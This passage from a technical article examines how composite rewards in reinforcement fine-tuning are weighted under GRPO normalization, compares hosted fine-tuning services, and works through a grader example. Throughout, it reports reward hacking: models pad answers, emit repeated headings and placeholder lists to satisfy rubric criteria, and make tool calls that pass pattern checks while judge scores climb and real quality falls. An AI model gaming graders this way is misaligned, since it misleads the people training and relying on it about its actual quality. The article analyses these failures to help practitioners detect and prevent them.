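Suppose a group contains a triage decision that the model gets right 10% of the time and a reminder to drink water that it includes 50% of the time. With an equally weighted sum, a ten-point improvement on either adds the same reward. With the group, if the two are independent, a ten-point improvement on triage adds five times as much reward as one on the reminder, because improving on an easy criterion adds little when the model rarely meets the hard one.

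Having the judge give one score for the whole checklist worked about as well as the strict gate, and so did giving partial credit for each group. None of these rewards gives separate credit for each criterion, and none restored appropriateness to its original level. In the grouped versions, the group scores are still added together, so the model can still gain by adding material. The untrained model scored high on appropriateness, but its answers were cautious and missed most of the detailed criteria.

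The effect also depends on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers could not fully explain the improvement in writing. In science, simply naming a topic rarely earned points, because the criteria required specific steps such as a derivation.

### Changing the checklist at every step

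Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did not change the criteria or their weights, but removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. They scored all the rollouts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable.

Without this change, an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on a medical test rose at first from both the training judge and a stronger judge. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Late in training, many responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy criteria like "well-organized" on every prompt.

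Removing half the criteria barely changed the peak but reduced the later decline. It raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. In science, the largest gains were on criteria that required comparisons, limitations and impact, which a template is unlikely to satisfy.

Random removal shrinks every criterion's average contribution by the same factor before group normalization, so it does not change their relative weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that it helps by making the signal noisier for responses that depend on a single criterion. Normalization may add to this effect. If only one criterion varies within a group, removing each criterion half the time halves how often that group contributes to training, but if five vary, at least one remains 97% of the time. Random removal therefore reduces the influence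 of groups in which a single easy criterion determines the ranking.

Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria whose results vary most within a group. It scored 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for the unmodified reward. Criteria with more varied results already have more influence under GRPO, and POW3R increases that influence further. The researchers suspect that this concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

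## Composite graders in hosted fine-tuning services

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can change the terms of a composite reward, their weights and any gates, but usually not the formula that turns rewards into advantages, because the provider runs the training.

### Which services remain

OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning was due to end sooner in practice, because OpenAI offers it only for o4-mini, which it scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026.

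Through its Azure cloud, Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. The base version of o4-mini was due to retire on October 16, 2026. Under its retirement schedule, Microsoft lets only existing customers continue training the model, until at least April 16, 2027. In November 2026, Microsoft also opened a preview of Programmed Training, in which the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the hardware (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*).

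Amazon Bedrock trains Amazon's own Nova models and several models with downloadable weights. *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) lists GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B among them. Seekr's *Reinforcement tuning* describes how the company's platform runs GRPO with one or more graders.

### Combining the terms

| Service | Combining terms | Reward metrics | Normalization |
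|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A formula over named graders | The total and each grader | No listed setting |
| Azure | The same kind of formula | The total | No listed setting |
| Bedrock | The customer's code returns one total | The total; the code can also return named terms | GRPO, run automatically |

OpenAI and Azure call a composite reward a multigrader. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the reward is for choosing the right label (yes, no or needs review), and half is for an explanation, which GPT-4o scores from 0 to 1. A model that guessed labels at random would be right a third of the time, so the label is probably the easier term.

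The formula can do more than add. Microsoft lists multiplication, minimum and maximum among the permitted operations, so a customer can write a gate as

0.9 * correct + 0.1 * correct * format

and can use the minimum to cap the easy terms at the score of the main one. A customer can also put the whole calculation into a single Python grader. On OpenAI's service this has a cost, because OpenAI plots one curve per grader and the separate terms would disappear from the charts.

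On Bedrock, the customer writes a small program that runs on Amazon's Lambda service. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* specifies that the program returns one total for each response and a list of named metrics. According to AWS, the dashboard plots reward scores, loss and accuracy. The customer can also have the program log every term for every response, which is enough to calculate each term's spread within each group.

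### Normalization behind the service

OpenAI describes its training only as policy-gradient updates, so customers cannot tell whether it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. They can get some idea by running two short jobs that differ only in the weight on the format term, such as 0.1 and 0.01. If format improves about equally fast in both, something is cancelling the weight, which could be group normalization or rescaling by an optimizer such as Adam. Either way, lowering the weight further is unlikely to help.

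People who train with an open library on their own machines can set the weights and replace the advantage formula, for example with decoupled normalization. Programmed Training should allow this too, because the customer writes the loop. On the other services, a customer can divide each score by a fixed standard deviation measured beforehand, but this only changes the weights, so it does not help in groups where just one term varies.

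### When the total rises and the answers get worse

OpenAI and Microsoft both warn customers about models that score well without doing the task, but their guides give no example of this happening to a customer. The closest accounts come from people who ran the training themselves.

In one run Verma mentions, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and accuracy diverge like this, Verma recommends first checking the components of the reward, then gating them on correctness. Removing the extra terms is not always safe. In Verma's search-agent runs, training collapsed when the reward measured only the answer, but not when it had several terms. Without terms for behaviour, the agent made excessive tool calls.

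The other account is anecdotal and comes from a Hugging Face forum post, *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*. The user trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Mac with four rollouts per prompt. The format score quickly rose to nearly 1, and then accuracy began to improve, so the easy term did not hold back the hard one for long. But the format score stopped at about 0.96, whereas supervised training on examples brought it to almost 100%.

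The user suspected that groups with only well-formatted responses no longer produced any format signal, while the penalty for drifting from the original model kept pushing the format back toward that model's. The claim about the missing signal is sound, because if 96% of rollouts are well formatted, about 85% of groups of four contain no failures. The post includes no run without the penalty, which would be needed to test the other claim. Another possible cause is that a small share of responses reach the length limit before closing their tags.

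*What's New in Microsoft Foundry Fine-Tuning* (Microsoft, 2026) lists two signs of trouble: evaluation scores that improve while the visible quality declines, and responses that satisfy the grader without doing what it was meant to measure, such as a wrong tool call that passes a pattern check. One of its remedies is partial credit across several dimensions, such as outcome, tool use and safety. Partial credit within the hard term can help a model that rarely succeeds, but separate points for other dimensions may add the kind of easy term that causes the problem, unless the designer gates them.

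### A check before training

Microsoft advises customers to measure the model on 10 to 100 examples before training, and to avoid rewards that are too sparse or too uniform. OpenAI also advises against training a model that already scores at the minimum or the maximum. These checks are sensible for a single score, but a composite reward can pass them because its easy terms vary, even if its hard term almost never varies.

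The formulas suggest a more specific check:

1. Choose about 50 prompts from the training set and sample eight responses to each, with the same instructions and reasoning effort as in the planned job.
2. Score every response on each term separately.
3. For each term, calculate the pass rate, the average spread within a group, and the weight times that spread.
4. Count the groups in which the hard term varies, the groups in which only easy terms vary, and the groups in which nothing varies.

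Each prompt needs more than one response to show how much the scores vary. If a language model scores the hard term, it should score the same responses twice. Otherwise, grader noise can make equally bad answers look as if they vary in quality.

None of this requires a training job. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* includes commands for running and validating a grader on its own, and Microsoft has equivalents for Azure. On SageMaker, Amazon's broader machine-learning platform, a customer can apply a reward function to a model before, during or after training, according to AWS's *RFT evaluation*.

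### A grader with four terms

Suppose a company wants good product descriptions and sets the reward to

R = 0.7 · quality + 0.1 · format + 0.1 · length + 0.1 · keywords

where every term is a yes-or-no check. The 50 groups turn out as follows:

| Number of groups | Quality | Format | Length | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 of 8 pass | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 32 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
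| 6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Quality varies in only eight groups. In 38 groups only easy terms vary, and in four groups no term varies. The last column of the next table gives each term's effective weight under GRPO. As before, this is calculated from the term's average push on its own logit, treating the terms as independent.

| Term | Nominal weight | Pass rate | Average spread | Weight × spread | Share of that column | Effective weight under GRPO |
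|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.7 | 8% | 0.08 | 0.056 | 42% | 14% |
| Format | 0.1 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.035 | 26% | 34% |
| Length | 0.1 | 98.5% | 0.04 | 0.004 | 3% | 7% |
| Keywords | 0.1 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.040 | 30% | 45% |

Quality has 70% of the nominal weight. If the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation, quality's effective weight is close to 42%, its share of weight times spread. If the trainer does divide, the effective weight falls to 14%. A customer who does not know the provider's formula can treat 14% to 42% as a rough range.

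This is not visible in the total score, which averages 0.29 and varies in 46 of the 50 groups, so it is neither sparse nor uniform. If training perfected the three easy terms and left quality at 8%, the total would rise to 0.36. Even if quality then fell to zero, the total would be 0.30, slightly higher than before training.

Fifty prompts give only a rough estimate of the share of groups in which quality varies. If quality varies in eight groups, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. If it varies in none, the true share could still be as high as 6% or 7%, so a larger sample would be worthwhile before giving up on the prompts.

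### Choosing a remedy

The same calculation shows how much each change would help:

| Change | Groups that contribute | Effective weight of quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 14% |
| Raise quality to 0.97 and cut the other terms to 0.01 each | 46 | 15% |
| Remove format and length | 40 | 19% |
| Replace 16 of the 32 prompts with easier ones | 46 | 43% |
| Gate the other three terms on quality | 8 | 91% |
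| Gate the terms and replace 16 prompts | 24 | 91% |

Changing the weights does almost nothing, because they cancel in most of the groups where quality is constant.

Length is saturated, so the customer can drop it. It contributes little overall, but in six groups it is the only term that varies, and there a single overlong response gets an advantage of −2.65. The customer should keep measuring length in case responses grow once the reward no longer limits them. Dropping terms is not enough, because even without format and length, keywords is the only term that varies in 32 groups and so supplies their entire signal.

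A gate on quality solves this, but then 42 of the 50 groups contribute nothing. The model needs help with the task itself on these prompts. OpenAI warns that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model with a success rate of zero, and the same applies to a hard term that no sampled response satisfies. Replacing 16 prompts with the table's easier ones, on which half the responses pass the quality check, triples the number of groups in which quality varies. The experiments on mixing easy and hard mathematics problems suggest choosing easier prompts closely related to the hard ones, since unrelated ones can slow learning.

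If the model almost never gets the format right, especially if the grader cannot read a badly formatted answer, supervised examples can teach the format before reinforcement learning begins. Microsoft advises against using reinforcement fine-tuning for formatting and instead recommends better prompts, supervised training or structured outputs, which force a response to follow a given template. On OpenAI's service and Azure, the customer can attach such a template to the training job, so a format term that only checks the template is unnecessary.

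OpenAI, Azure and Bedrock let customers drop terms, write gates and change the prompts, because these changes affect only the grader and the data. Customers can start with supervised examples only if the service offers both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning for the same model and lets one job continue from the result of another.

### Watching each term during training

On OpenAI's service, the individual grader curves are the most useful to watch. The validation curves are better than the training curves because each training step uses different prompts, which alone can make its average jump. If the quality curve stays flat while the format and keyword curves climb, the total is rising because of format and keywords rather than better quality.

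Azure evaluates the model automatically at each checkpoint (Lee, 2025), but its listed training metrics cover only the total reward. Customers can track quality by collecting responses from several checkpoints to prompts outside the training set and scoring them on quality alone, which is worth doing on any service. If the quality score depends on finding an answer inside a tag or box, the held-out scoring should also accept a clear answer elsewhere, so that better formatting is not mistaken for better answers.

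Separate scores also matter when choosing a checkpoint. OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest total validation reward. Suppose that halfway through the run, quality has reached 12%, format 90%, length 99% and keywords 80%, for a total of 0.353. If quality later falls to 8% while the easy terms reach 100%, the total is 0.356, and the worse model ranks higher. Pausing a job also creates a checkpoint, so a customer who sees quality peak can pause the job to save that model.

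The held-out set has to be large enough to show such differences. Verma reports that the ranking of models changed when an evaluation set grew from 36 samples to 500. With a true pass rate of 8% and one response per prompt, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points for 36 prompts and 1.2 points for 500. The smaller set could easily miss a rise from 8% to 12%.
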